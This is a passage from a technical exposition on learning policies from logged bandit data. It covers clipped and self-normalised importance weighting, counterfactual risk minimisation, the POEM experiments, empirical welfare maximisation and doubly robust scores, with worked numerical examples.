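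R̂_M(π) = (1/n) · Σ ℓᵢ · min{M, wᵢ}.

For a policy that picks one action in each context, capping the weights at M gives the same result as Strehl and colleagues' method of raising small propensities to a floor, with the floor at 1/M. The two methods differ for policies that randomise. For example, a policy that copies the logging policy has a weight of 1 on every record, so the cap does not affect it, but the floor would still shrink its weights on rare actions.

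Clipping reduces the variance but introduces a bias. No loss is positive, so reducing a weight never lowers the estimated risk. The expected clipped risk R_M(π) is therefore at least as high as the true risk R(π).

Suppose weights are capped at 10, and an action has a propensity of 0.02 and an average reward of 0.9. A policy that always takes this action matches 2% of the records, each of which should have a weight of 50. With the cap, the policy's estimated value is on average 0.02 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.18. An action with a propensity of 0.5 and an average reward of 0.3 has a weight of 2, which is below the cap, so its estimate stays at 0.3. The worse action therefore has the higher estimate, and more data would not change this. Aouali and Sakhi (2025), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, showed that with a floor τ on propensities and unlimited data, the clipped estimate is highest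 for the action with the largest p·r/max{p, τ}, where p is the action's propensity and r its average reward.

### The empirical Bernstein bound

Bernstein's inequality requires the true variance, which nobody knows for a policy that has never run. Maurer and Pontil proved that the sample variance s² can take its place. For n independent draws of a quantity between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

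true mean ≤ sample mean + √(2s²·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The form is the same as in Bernstein's inequality, with somewhat larger constants, so not knowing the variance costs little.

This inequality covers one policy chosen in advance. Maurer and Pontil also proved a version for a whole class, which Swaminathan and Joachims adapted to logs. With at least 16 records, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π in the class satisfies

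R(π) ≤ R̂_M(π) + √(18·s²(π)·Q/n) + 15·M·Q/(n − 1), where Q = ln(10·N/δ).

- R(π) is the true risk, without clipping, and R̂_M(π) is the clipped estimate.
- s²(π) is the sample variance of the clipped terms ℓᵢ·min{M, wᵢ}. It differs from policy to policy, and the learner can compute it from the log.
- The last term allows for the largest possible size of a single term, M. It is the same for every policy and shrinks like 1/n, faster than the square-root term.
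- N is the covering number, which measures the size of the class.

The covering number replaces the number of labellings used in the supervised theory. Randomised policies can assign any probabilities between 0 and 1, so there may be infinitely many of them even on a fixed set of records. For a given set of 2n records, each policy's clipped terms, divided by M, form a list of 2n numbers. Consider the smallest collection of lists such that every policy's list is within 1/n of one of them in every entry. The covering number is the largest size this collection can have over all sets of 2n records. The definition uses 2n records rather than n because the proof again uses an imaginary second sample of the same size.

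The rest of the proof is short:

1. The quantity 1 + ℓ·min{M, w}/M always lies between 0 and 1, so Maurer and Pontil's bound applies to it.
2. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by M turns this into a bound on the clipped risk R_M(π).
3. The true risk is no higher than the clipped risk, so the bound holds for the true risk too.

The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With 10,000 records, a cap of 20, a covering number of only 1,000 and δ at 5 per cent, Q is about 12.2. The last term alone is 0.37, on a scale where the best and worst possible risks differ by 1. In the earlier two-action example, the square-root term would be about 0.08 for the policy that chooses the common action and 0.46 for the one that chooses the rare action. The bound is more useful for choosing between policies, because it penalises each one according to the noise in its own estimate.

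### Counterfactual risk minimisation

The last term of the bound is the same for every policy in the class, so it does not affect which policy has the lowest bound. The factor √(18Q) is also the same for all of them, and Swaminathan and Joachims replaced it with a constant λ that the user can tune. Their principle, counterfactual risk minimisation (CRM), is to choose the policy that minimises

R̂_M(π) + λ·√(s²(π)/n).

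The square root is the estimated standard error. In terms of value, CRM maximises the estimated value minus λ standard errors, the same correction as in the 100-policy example, where λ was 3. With λ at zero, CRM reduces to plain weighting with clipped weights. Swaminathan and Joachims named CRM by analogy with Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, which also picks the rule with the lowest upper bound on its risk. Vapnik's method penalises a rule for the size of its class, while CRM's penalty also varies between policies in the same class.

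The penalty also changes the guarantee on regret. Let π* be any policy in the class, such as the best one, and let λ be √(18Q), so that the bound holds as stated. The argument follows one that Maurer and Pontil gave for ordinary losses:

1. The learned policy's true risk is at most its penalised score plus the last term of the bound.
2. Its penalised score is no higher than that of π*, because CRM picked the lowest.
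3. The penalised score of π* is, with high probability, at most its clipped risk plus a multiple of its own standard error and a term that shrinks like 1/n.

The regret against π* is therefore at most the clipping bias of π*, plus a multiple of its standard error, plus terms that shrink like 1/n, and does not depend on the noise of the other policies. In the 100-policy example, this guarantee depends on the standard error of 0.01, while a guarantee for plain maximisation has to allow for the errors of 0.10. The guarantee is weak, however, if the log gives an imprecise estimate for the best policy. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) credits Swaminathan and Joachims with introducing this approach, now called pessimism, to logged data. Later researchers developed it in several forms.

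A policy can have low variance without resembling the logging policy. London and Sandler (2018) point out in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that a policy avoiding every logged action has zero variance. Its estimated reward is also zero, the worst possible score when losses lie between −1 and 0.

### The POEM algorithm

Swaminathan and Joachims applied CRM to multi-label classification, where an action is a set of labels, such as the topics of a news article. With q labels there are 2^q possible actions, so 22 labels give more than four million. Beygelzimer and Langford's offset tree would need storage proportional to the number of actions, and its regret guarantee would include a factor of 2^q − 1.

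Their algorithm, Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models (POEM), searches among policies of the form

π_w(a|x) = exp(w·φ(x, a))/Z(x).

Here φ(x, a) is a list of features of the context and action, w is the list of weights to learn, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this application Z(x) is a product with one factor per label, so POEM can compute it without summing over all 2^q actions.

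The standard error makes the objective hard to optimise with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for large datasets. This method updates the weights after each small batch of records, so it needs an objective that is a sum over records, but the standard error depends on all of them at once. POEM replaces the standard error with an upper bound that is such a sum, built from the clipped terms and their squares. After each pass through the data, POEM recalculates the bound so that it equals the standard error at the current weights. The objective is not convex, so the algorithm may stop at a local optimum.

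### Experiments with four artificial logs

Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four multi-label datasets for which they had all the correct labels, so they could measure each policy's risk directly on test examples. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the labelled training examples, then went through the training set four times, using this policy to pick a set of labels for each example. The log recorded how many labels were wrong but not which ones. They repeated the procedure ten times.

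The table shows the average number of wrong labels per test example, so lower is better. Plain weighting is the same method without the variance penalty. The batch versions use the whole log for each update, and the stochastic versions use 100 records at a time. The fully supervised model learned from all the correct labels.

| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 6 | 14 | 22 | 4 |
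| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Plain weighting, batch | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM, batch | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Plain weighting, stochastic | 1.519 | 4.614 | 3.023 | 1.118 |
| POEM, stochastic | 1.143 | 4.517 | 2.522 | 0.996 |
| Fully supervised model | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

POEM had a lower loss than plain weighting in all eight comparisons, and every difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. But the size of the reduction varied from 0.3% (LYRL, batch) to 25% (Scene, stochastic).

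Some of the larger gains may come from easier optimisation rather than better handling of noise. On Scene, plain weighting had a loss of 1.519 with stochastic updates and 1.193 with batch updates. That difference of 0.326 is far larger than the 0.025 by which the penalty reduced the loss with batch updates. The best evidence for the penalty comes from TMC, where it reduced the loss by 22% with batch updates and 17% with stochastic updates.

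Batch POEM closed only 39% to 55% of the distance between the logging policy and the supervised model. Both models use the same linear form, so approximation error does not explain the remaining gap. The supervised model had much more information. On Yeast, one correctly labelled example gives the loss of all 16,384 possible sets of labels, while a log record gives the loss of one. POEM's loss on Yeast fell as Swaminathan and Joachims used more passes to create the log, up to 256.

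They also varied the quality of the logging policy on Yeast by training it on between 1% and 100% of the labelled examples. A better logging policy produces more records of good decisions but is also harder to improve on. In every case, POEM found a policy at least as good as the logging policy.

An experiment on LYRL varied the randomness of the logging policy by multiplying its weights by a factor of between 0.5 and 32. A larger factor concentrates the probability on the policy's most probable action. As long as some randomness remained, POEM improved on both the logging policy and a deterministic version of it that always took the most probable action. From a factor of about 16, the logs contained almost no evidence about other actions from which to learn an improvement, and POEM only matched the deterministic version.

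An extended version of the paper, *Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), adds a pilot study at the financial media company Bloomberg. The task was to pick the best answer to a user's query, or none, and the feedback was a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. From about 4,000 training records, POEM learned a policy that improved the feedback by an estimated 30% over the existing system, while the policy learned with plain weighting was an estimated 3.5% worse than that system. Both figures are weighted estimates from about 500 held-out records, and Swaminathan and Joachims did not report a live test, so the pilot is much weaker evidence than the results on the four datasets.

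### Later tests on larger problems

London and Sandler reran POEM on logs made from two collections of labelled images. The figures below give the average reward, which is the probability of choosing the correct label.

| | Fashion-MNIST (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| Plain weighting | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| POEM | 0.806 | 0.334 |
| Weighting with a penalty for distance from the logging policy | 0.796 | 0.555 |

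On Fashion-MNIST, POEM beat plain weighting again. On CIFAR-100, it did slightly worse than plain weighting, and both did worse than the logging policy. London and Sandler's method replaced the variance penalty with a penalty on the distance between the new policy's parameters and those of the logging policy. It did far better on CIFAR-100. They suggested that the larger number of actions and features made the problem harder, and that their method benefited from treating the logging policy as a good starting point.

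Aouali and Sakhi found a similar weakness in problems with between 60,000 and a million actions. Neither the variance penalty nor several later forms of pessimism beat a simpler objective based on the logarithm of the policy's probabilities, whatever the strength of the penalty. They attribute this to optimisation, since weighted estimates of value have many poor local optima when there are many actions. The algorithm may therefore fail to find a policy with a low upper bound on risk, even if one exists. Very strong regularisation towards the logging policy makes the search easier but keeps the learned policy too close to it.

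### Why the penalised score is not a ranking

Even with perfect optimisation, CRM compares policies by their worst plausible risks rather than their true risks. Suppose policy A has an estimated value of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.01, and policy B has an estimated value of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.10. After subtracting three standard errors, A scores 0.47 and B scores 0.30. An organisation that wants to avoid a bad outcome has good reason to choose A, but the scores do not show that A is better, and B has the higher estimated value.

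The order also depends on λ, with B scoring higher when λ is below about 1.1 and A scoring higher when it is above. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) criticises POEM and similar methods for not connecting their penalties to statistical significance. A high penalised score therefore does not establish that a new policy would be a significant improvement on the old one.

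Maurer and Pontil warned that a variance penalty does harm when the better options are also noisier, though they thought this situation somewhat unnatural. It is more natural in a decision log, where the noisy policies are those that depart most from past practice. If past practice was poor, the best policy may be among them, and the penalty counts against it until the log contains enough of its actions.

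In their experiments, Swaminathan and Joachims trained policies with several values of λ instead of using the theorem's value. They then chose the policy with the best weighted estimate on a held-out quarter of the log, without applying a variance penalty at this step.

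## 2015: rules that score well by matching or avoiding the log

A variance penalty guards against policies with noisy estimates. It does not fully solve a problem that Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) found in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* and called propensity overfitting. In a flexible class, a policy can get an excellent estimate by choosing the logged actions as often as possible, or as rarely as possible, almost regardless of the outcomes. They used losses, so lower values are better.

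### Copying twenty records

Their example has k contexts and k actions, both numbered 1 to k. The right action in each context is the one with the same number, and it has a loss of −2. Every other action has a loss of −1. All contexts are equally common, and the logging policy picks actions uniformly at random, so every propensity is 1/k. The policy class contains every function from contexts to actions. The best policy always takes the right action, so its true risk is −2.

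Suppose k is 1,000 and the log has 20 records, each from a different context. One policy in the class copies the logged action in all 20 contexts. Each match has a weight of 1,000, so the policy's estimated risk is −1,000 if all 20 losses are −1, and lower if any of them is −2. But no policy can have a true risk below −2. The estimate does not depend on what the policy does in the other 980 contexts. If the policy acts at random there, its true risk is about −1, which is close to the worst possible.

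The best policy matches a record only if the logging policy happened to take the right action, which has a chance of one in 1,000. With probability 0.999^20, or 98%, it matches none of the 20 records, and its estimated risk is 0. In nearly all other cases it matches one, and the estimate is −2 × 1,000/20 = −100. The average over all possible logs is −2, because the estimate is unbiased, but no single log of 20 records gives a figure near −2. A standard error of 0.2 would take about 100,000 records. (A reviewer of *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* queried the claim that this estimate concentrates around −2, and Swaminathan and Joachims replied that they meant "around -2 or larger".)

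Even 100,000 records would not be enough for ERM to find the best policy. If n records cover l different contexts, a policy that copies one logged action in each of them has an estimated risk of −k·l/n or lower. If 100,000 records cover all 1,000 contexts, its estimated risk is −10 or lower.

Overfitting to labelled examples is never this extreme, because a classifier's sample risk cannot fall below the lowest possible loss. The learner here is also overfitting to something different, the logging policy's random choices, since the losses in this example contain no noise. *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke, 2018) points out that this kind of overfitting adds to the usual overfitting to the losses.

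Counterfactual risk minimisation, which adds a multiple of the standard error to each estimate, does not help here. When all 20 losses are −1, the copying policy's 20 weighted terms are all −1,000, so their sample variance is zero and so is the added penalty. Capping the weights at M changes the estimate to −M but leaves the variance at zero.

### Why adding a constant changes the winner

Adding 2 to every loss gives the right action a loss of 0 and every other action a loss of 1. Every policy's true risk rises by 2, so the policies' true order stays the same. Their estimated risks don't all rise by 2, so the estimated order can change. The table shows the usual case, in which none of the 20 logged actions was right.

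| Policy | Average weight | Estimated risk with losses of −2 and −1 | Estimated risk with losses of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies all 20 logged actions | 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Avoids all 20 logged actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the right action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The copying policy goes from having the best estimate to having the worst. The lowest estimate is now 0, and any policy that avoids the logged actions achieves it. About 98% of the policies in the class avoid those actions, and a learner cannot tell from the log which of them is best.

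In supervised learning, every example counts exactly once for every classifier, so adding a constant C to the losses adds C to every sample risk and leaves the order alone. With a log, a record counts according to its weight. Adding C therefore changes the estimated risk from R̂(π) to R̂(π) + C·Ŝ(π), where

Ŝ(π) = (1/n) · Σ π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/pᵢ

is the policy's average weight. Since Ŝ differs between policies, a large positive C favours policies that avoid the log, and a large negative C favours policies that copy it. The same thing happened in the six-person training log, where D's low earnings counted in favour of training her because they were above zero.

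In their first paper, Swaminathan and Joachims had already noticed that positive losses favour policies that avoid the log, so they scaled losses to lie between −1 and 0. In the example, this scaling would also stop the copying policy from winning, since wrong actions would have a loss of 0 and nearly all logs would produce a tie. But it does not prevent copying in general. Most of the logged label sets in their multi-label datasets were partly right, so the losses for these sets stayed below zero after scaling, and a policy could still lower its estimate by matching more of them.

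### The average weight as a warning sign

For any policy fixed before anyone sees the data, the average weight has an expected value of 1. This follows from the earlier proof of unbiasedness with every reward set to 1, because the propensities cancel and the policy's probabilities add up to 1. It therefore requires the same conditions of overlap and correct propensities.

An average weight far from 1 is therefore a sign that the log gives a poor estimate of the policy's value. The policy itself may still be good, since the best policy in the example has an average weight of 0 in 98% of logs.

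Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, used this check on Criteo's log of more than 103 million banner advertisements, each showing between one and six products. They evaluated a policy that picks products uniformly at random, which involves no learning and so cannot overfit. Its average weight was 0.982 for banners with one product. For banners with five, it was 0.373, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.115, which excludes the known expectation of 1. Much of the expectation comes from very rare records with enormous weights, and even three million banners contained too few of them. The confidence interval was unreliable for the same reason.

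### Dividing by the average weight

Since the average weight has a known expectation, it can correct the estimate as well as check it. Write wᵢ for the weight of record i and ℓᵢ for its loss. The true risk is E[wℓ], and E[w] is 1, so the true risk is also E[wℓ]/E[w]. Replacing both expectations with sample averages gives the self-normalised estimate:

R̂_SN(π) = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ = R̂(π)/Ŝ(π).

Statisticians had used this ratio in simulations since the 1950s. Swaminathan and Joachims applied it to learning from logs because it removes both oddities in their example.

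- It is a weighted average of the observed losses, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. The copying policy's estimate changes from −1,000 to −1, close to its true risk.
- Adding C to every loss adds exactly C to every policy's estimate, so the order of the policies stays the same. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, show that its gradient, which tells a learning algorithm how to adjust the policy, depends only on the differences between the rewards of pairs of records.

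The self-normalised estimate is slightly biased, because the expectation of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expectations. The bias shrinks like 1/n, faster than the standard error's 1/√n. The estimate is also consistent, because as the log grows, the average of wᵢℓᵢ approaches the true risk and the average weight approaches 1, so their ratio approaches the true risk.

This proof of consistency covers one fixed policy at a time, which is not enough for ERM, because ERM's guarantee depends on G, the largest error anywhere in the class. The estimate is also undefined (zero divided by zero) for a policy that matches no records. In the example, the best policy matches no records in 98% of logs.

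The self-normalised estimate is biased but usually has less variance. In the earlier log of 1,000 records, the logging policy took one action 5% of the time, and that action earned a reward of 1 in half the cases. The standard error for "always take the rare action" falls from 0.099 to about 0.071, because chance variation in the number of matching records no longer matters. The reduction can be far larger. In a simulation with rankings of 14 items, *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) found that self-normalising one weighted estimate raised its squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0 but cut its variance from 314 to 6.5.

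Subtracting a well-chosen constant, β, can do better still. This estimator, again stated for rewards, subtracts β from each reward before weighting and adds it back to the final average. It is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that in large samples self-normalisation is equivalent to setting β to the policy's own value. The β that minimises variance is Cov(w, wr)/Var(w), which generally differs from that value. Jeunen and Gupta still regard self-normalisation as a stable default for very small samples.

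### The Norm-POEM experiments

Norm-POEM replaces the plain estimate in the POEM algorithm with the self-normalised one and uses a matching formula for the variance penalty. Swaminathan and Joachims tested it on the same four datasets, with logs made the same way. They ran both algorithms with losses shifted to be all positive or all negative.

The average weights of the learned policies showed propensity overfitting on every dataset. POEM's were between 0.00 and 0.27 with positive losses, and between 1.23 and 5.35 with negative losses. Norm-POEM's were between 0.82 and 0.98 with losses of either sign. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test example over ten runs.

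| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.511 | 5.577 | 3.442 | 1.459 |
| POEM, positive losses | 2.059 | 5.441 | 17.305 | 2.399 |
| POEM, negative losses | 1.200 | 4.520 | 2.152 | 0.914 |
| Norm-POEM, positive losses | 1.058 | 3.881 | 2.079 | 0.799 |
| Norm-POEM, negative losses | 1.045 | 3.876 | 2.072 | 0.799 |
| Norm-POEM without the variance penalty | 1.072 | 3.905 | 3.609 | 0.806 |
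| Fully supervised model | 0.657 | 2.830 | 1.187 | 0.222 |

On TMC, POEM with positive losses got 17.305 of the 22 labels wrong on average. Guessing each label at random would get 11 wrong. The logging policy was right about most labels, so a policy that avoided its choices was wrong about most of them. Norm-POEM got 2.079 wrong.

That comparison exaggerates the practical benefit, because POEM as published uses negative losses. Norm-POEM's loss was lower than that version's by about 13% on Scene and LYRL, 14% on Yeast and 4% on TMC. All four differences were statistically significant.

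The gains were also uneven between runs. In their reply to reviewers, Swaminathan and Joachims listed the ten runs on Yeast and wrote that Norm-POEM won every time, but their figures show that POEM won the fifth run, by 4.206 to 4.359. Norm-POEM's advantage was more than 1.0 in the five runs with the best logging policies and at most 0.32 in the other five. With only ten runs, the link with the logging policy may be a coincidence, but the average clearly combines two quite different kinds of result.

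Even with normalisation, removing variance regularisation raised the loss on all four datasets, significantly so on all except Yeast. Three of the increases were below 3%, but on TMC the loss rose from 2.072 to 3.609, so normalisation alone did worse than the logging policy on that dataset.

The ratio is not a sum over records, so it does not suit stochastic gradient descent. Swaminathan and Joachims used the whole log for every update. Norm-POEM was faster than POEM run the same way, taking 228 seconds on TMC against 717, because it needed fewer updates. Joachims and colleagues later made stochastic updates possible by subtracting a constant from every loss and minimising the plain estimate. They repeat this with several constants and keep the policy with the best self-normalised estimate.

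### Scoring well on a few good records

A policy can still get a higher self-normalised estimate by matching some records and not others. The six-person training log is an example, with earnings as the reward, so higher is better. Under plain weighting, the best cut-off was 12 years of schooling, with an estimate of $20,500. That policy has an average weight of 1.25, so normalisation reduces its estimate to $16,400. The highest self-normalised estimate is $18,667, for a cut-off of 10 years, compared with $18,250 for 11 years.

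The last two policies differ only in that the lower cut-off leaves C untrained. C earned $17,000 after training, and nobody knows what C would have earned without it. Leaving C untrained removes C's record from the estimate, which raises the average because $17,000 was below it. The estimate for the lower cut-off is based on only two people.

Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that this is a general weakness. A policy attains the highest possible self-normalised estimate if it gives some probability to at least one record with the best reward in the log and none to any record with a lower reward. In the example with 1,000 contexts, if the log contains one right action, a policy that matches only that record has an estimated risk of −2, the same as the best policy, whatever it does in the other 999 contexts. When rewards are noisy,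 the best reward in the log may be due to luck. The variance penalty does not correct this weakness either, because records with the same reward have no spread.

Lawrence and colleagues also point out that when a policy stops taking a logged action, the estimate does not depend on which action it takes instead, which could be worse. A model that predicts the rewards of unlogged actions can help. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) adapted a German-to-English translation system to transcripts of talks, using simulated feedback on its own translations. They measured quality by BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. With a randomised log, self-normalised weighting raised the score from 22.76 to 23.34, and adding a reward model raised it to 24.85. A system tuned on the correct translations reached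 25.58.

Self-normalisation can mislead even when it is used only to evaluate a given policy. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) evaluated the latest policy of a tutoring system that had changed its choice of exercises over many rounds. The plain estimate was too low. The self-normalised estimate was too high because it put most of its weight on the late rounds, when rewards were high.

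Restricting the policy class makes it harder for a policy to score well by matching or avoiding particular records. Suppose that, in the 1,000-context example, the system's designers knew that the right action was always the context's number plus some fixed shift, wrapping round after 1,000. The class would then hold only 1,000 policies, one for each shift, and it is extremely unlikely that any of them would match all 20 records in a log. With plain weighting and the original losses, the lowest estimate from 20 records would usually be −50 instead of −1,000, which is still far too low. With 100,000 records, the wrong policies would have estimates of about −1, with a standard error of 0.1, and the right one would have an estimate of about −2, with a standard error of 0.2. ERM would then almost always find the best policy, whereas in the unrestricted class a policy that copies the log would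 still have the lowest estimate, at −10 or lower.

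## From 2015: guarantees for restricted classes of treatment rules

Few policies in a small class can score well by luck. Kitagawa and Tetenov used this to derive a guarantee for decisions with two actions, treating a person or not. Their method, first circulated in March 2015, picks the policy with the highest inverse propensity estimate from a class that the organisation fixes in advance. They call it empirical welfare maximisation (EWM), because economists call the value of a policy its welfare. An organisation may have to restrict the class because the law forbids some policies or its staff need a simple eligibility score.

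### The method and its guarantee

Write a = 1 for treatment and a = 0 for no treatment, and let e(x) be the probability that the logging policy treated a person with context x. EWM picks the policy π in the class that maximises

V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σ [π(xᵢ)·aᵢ·rᵢ/e(xᵢ) + (1 − π(xᵢ))·(1 − aᵢ)·rᵢ/(1 − e(xᵢ))].

This is the inverse propensity estimate written out for two actions. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

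- There is no hidden confounding: among people with the same context, the logged action is independent of the potential outcomes.
- Outcomes are bounded. They lie between −M/2 and M/2, so M is the width of their range.
- There is overlap: e(x) lies between τ and 1 − τ in every context, for some τ above zero.
- The policy class has a finite VC dimension, d.

Under these assumptions, for every sample size and every distribution,

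expected regret against the best in class ≤ C · (M/τ) · √(d/n),

where C is a fixed constant and the expectation is over the logs that might have arisen. Kitagawa and Tetenov also proved a lower bound. For any learning method, some distribution that satisfies the assumptions gives an expected regret of at least 0.03 · M · √(d/n), provided n is at least 16d. Both bounds shrink like √(d/n), so no method has a faster worst-case rate than EWM.

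The lower and upper bounds are numerically far apart. For the JTPA log, with earnings between $0 and $60,000 and linear rules in two variables (d = 3), the lower bound is about $32 per person. If one unspecified constant in the proof of the upper bound equals 1, C is roughly 80 and the upper bound is about $250,000, more than the entire range of earnings. The theorems show how quickly regret shrinks as the log grows, but they do not give a useful figure for regret at a particular log size.

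As with any plain weighted estimate, adding a constant to every outcome can change which policy scores highest. Kitagawa and Tetenov suggest first subtracting the average outcome in the log from every outcome, which preserves the √(d/n) rate. In their simulations, this version was never much worse than the original, and much better when the average outcome was very far from zero.

EWM can also allow for a limited budget. Suppose the office can train only 10% of applicants, but a policy selects 20%. Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that a lottery then allocates the places among those selected, so the policy achieves half the gain it would if all of them were trained. They maximise an estimate of this reduced gain, and the regret still shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

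### Why regret shrinks at this rate

The upper bound follows from the three-line argument for ERM, with one extra observation about weighted rewards:

1. The regret is at most 2G, where G is the largest gap between estimated and true value in the class.
2. Each record adds one fixed number to the estimate if the policy treats that person and another if it does not. Two policies that treat the same people in the log therefore have the same estimate, so weighting the rewards does not make the class any more complex. The VC dimension limits the number of different estimates, just as it limits the number of labellings in classification.
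3. No record adds more than M/(2τ) in absolute value. The argument with an imaginary second sample then shows that the average of G is at most a constant times (M/τ) · √(d/n). A technique called chaining, which avoids counting nearly identical policies separately, removes the logarithm that a simpler proof would leave.

For the lower bound, Kitagawa and Tetenov constructed a problem that is hard for every method. It has d equally common contexts that the class can shatter, and the logging policy assigns treatment with probability ½. The outcome is ±½ with treatment and 0 without it. Treatment raises the average outcome by γ in some contexts and lowers it by γ in others, with no pattern a learner could use. They set γ to √(d/n).

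Each context then has about n/(2d) treated records, and the effect is about 1.4 standard errors from zero, however long the log is. A learner that uses the average outcome gets the sign wrong about 8% of the time, and each mistake means a loss of γ. With enough data, the learner could reliably determine the sign of any fixed effect, but for a log of any given length, some effects are too small for this.

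### A good policy without a good model of effects

An office can find a good policy in a restricted class just by comparing averages over the groups of people that different policies would treat. These averages are much easier to estimate than whether training helps or harms in every context, which the office must know to find the first-best policy.

Suppose the context has ten variables and the effect of training varies smoothly with them. Kitagawa and Tetenov state that, for one common method and moderate smoothness, the error in the estimated effects shrinks roughly like n^(−1/7). Halving this error takes about 128 times as much data, while halving the bound on EWM's regret takes four times as much. Athey and Wager, in *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2021), call this difference a key insight of Kitagawa and Tetenov's paper.

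EWM also avoids the direct method's dependence on realizability. Even if the true effects are not linear, EWM approaches the best linear policy as the log grows, while a linear regression may not. (In the JTPA data, the two methods gave prior earnings weights of opposite sign.)

### The benchmark is the best policy in the class

This guarantee does not show how good the best policy in the class is. A class with only two policies, training everyone and training no one, has VC dimension 1, so its bound is lower than the one for linear rules, even though neither policy distinguishes between applicants. Kitagawa and Tetenov note that their measure of regret ignores any gain from choosing a richer class. Stoye's negative result for continuous contexts does not apply to this measure, because it concerns regret against the first-best policy.

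A policy from outside the class can have negative regret. If the first-best policy is not in the class, a flexible method that approaches it will eventually do better than every policy in the class.

The benchmark also depends on the population. The first-best policy is the same wherever people in the same context respond to treatment the same way, but the best policy in a restricted class changes with how common each context is. In the earlier example, the best policy that used only schooling trained every applicant with little schooling, because the half with low prior earnings gained $2,000 each and the rest lost $1,000 each. If only a quarter of such applicants in another town have low prior earnings, training them all loses an average of $250 per applicant, so the best schooling policy there does not train them.

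When contexts occur with different frequencies in the new population than in the log, Kitagawa and Tetenov multiply each record's weight by its context's frequency in the new population divided by that context's frequency in the log. The 1/√n rate then applies to the new population, as long as this ratio is known and bounded.

### When the propensities are estimates

The guarantee assumes that the organisation knows e(x). If the analyst has to estimate e(x), Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound shrinks at the rate 1/√n or the rate at which the errors in the weighted rewards shrink, whichever is slower.

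The 1/√n rate still holds if the propensities follow a formula with a few unknown parameters, such as a logistic regression, and the analyst uses the right formula. More flexible estimates usually converge more slowly. If the error shrinks like n^(−1/4), for example, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four. Replacing the weighted rewards with predicted treatment effects leads to the same problem, because the bound then depends on the error in the predictions. Kitagawa and Tetenov did not prove lower bounds for these cases, so the methods may perform better than the bounds guarantee.

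### Doubly robust scores

Athey and Wager restored the 1/√n rate by combining both kinds of estimate. Their method gives each person a score, Γ, which estimates the effect of treatment. Let r̂(x, 1) and r̂(x, 0) be the predicted rewards with and without treatment, and ê(x) the estimated propensity of treatment. The score is

- Γ = r̂(x, 1) − r̂(x, 0) + (r − r̂(x, 1))/ê(x) for a treated person, and
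- Γ = r̂(x, 1) − r̂(x, 0) − (r − r̂(x, 0))/(1 − ê(x)) for an untreated person.

The score starts from the predicted effect and corrects it by the error in predicting the person's own outcome, weighted by inverse propensity. The statisticians James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao introduced scores of this kind in 1994. Athey and Wager choose the policy that maximises

(1/n) · Σ (2π(xᵢ) − 1) · Γᵢ,

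which adds the scores of the people the policy treats and subtracts the scores of the rest.

Person A in the training log earned $14,000 after training. Suppose a model predicts that she would earn $15,000 with training and $12,000 without it. Her propensity was two thirds, so her weight is 1.5 and her score is 3,000 + (14,000 − 15,000) × 1.5 = $1,500. Plain weighting would count her as $21,000 in favour of training. Person E earned $21,000 without training, and his weight is 3. If the model predicts $22,000 with training and $20,000 without it, his score is 2,000 − (21,000 − 20,000) × 3 = −$1,000. Plain weighting would count him as $63,000 against training. The doubly robust scores are smaller in magnitude because the model predicts most of each person's earnings, so the weights multiply only the prediction errors.

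The main benefit comes when both models are wrong. Suppose that people in some context would earn $15,000 on average if trained, but the model predicts $14,000. The true probability of training is 0.5, but the estimate is 0.4. The table shows each method's average estimate of earnings after training.

| Method | Calculation | Result ($) | Error ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 14,000 | 14,000 | −1,000 |
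| Inverse propensity alone | 15,000 × 0.5/0.4 | 18,750 | +3,750 |
| Doubly robust | 14,000 + (15,000 − 14,000) × 0.5/0.4 | 15,250 | +250 |

The doubly robust error is the product of the two models' errors, divided by the estimated propensity: (−1,000) × (−0.1)/0.4 = 250. It is zero if either model is correct. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records, their product shrinks like n^(−1/2). With 10,000 records, for example, two errors of 0.1 have a product of 0.01, or 1/√10,000.

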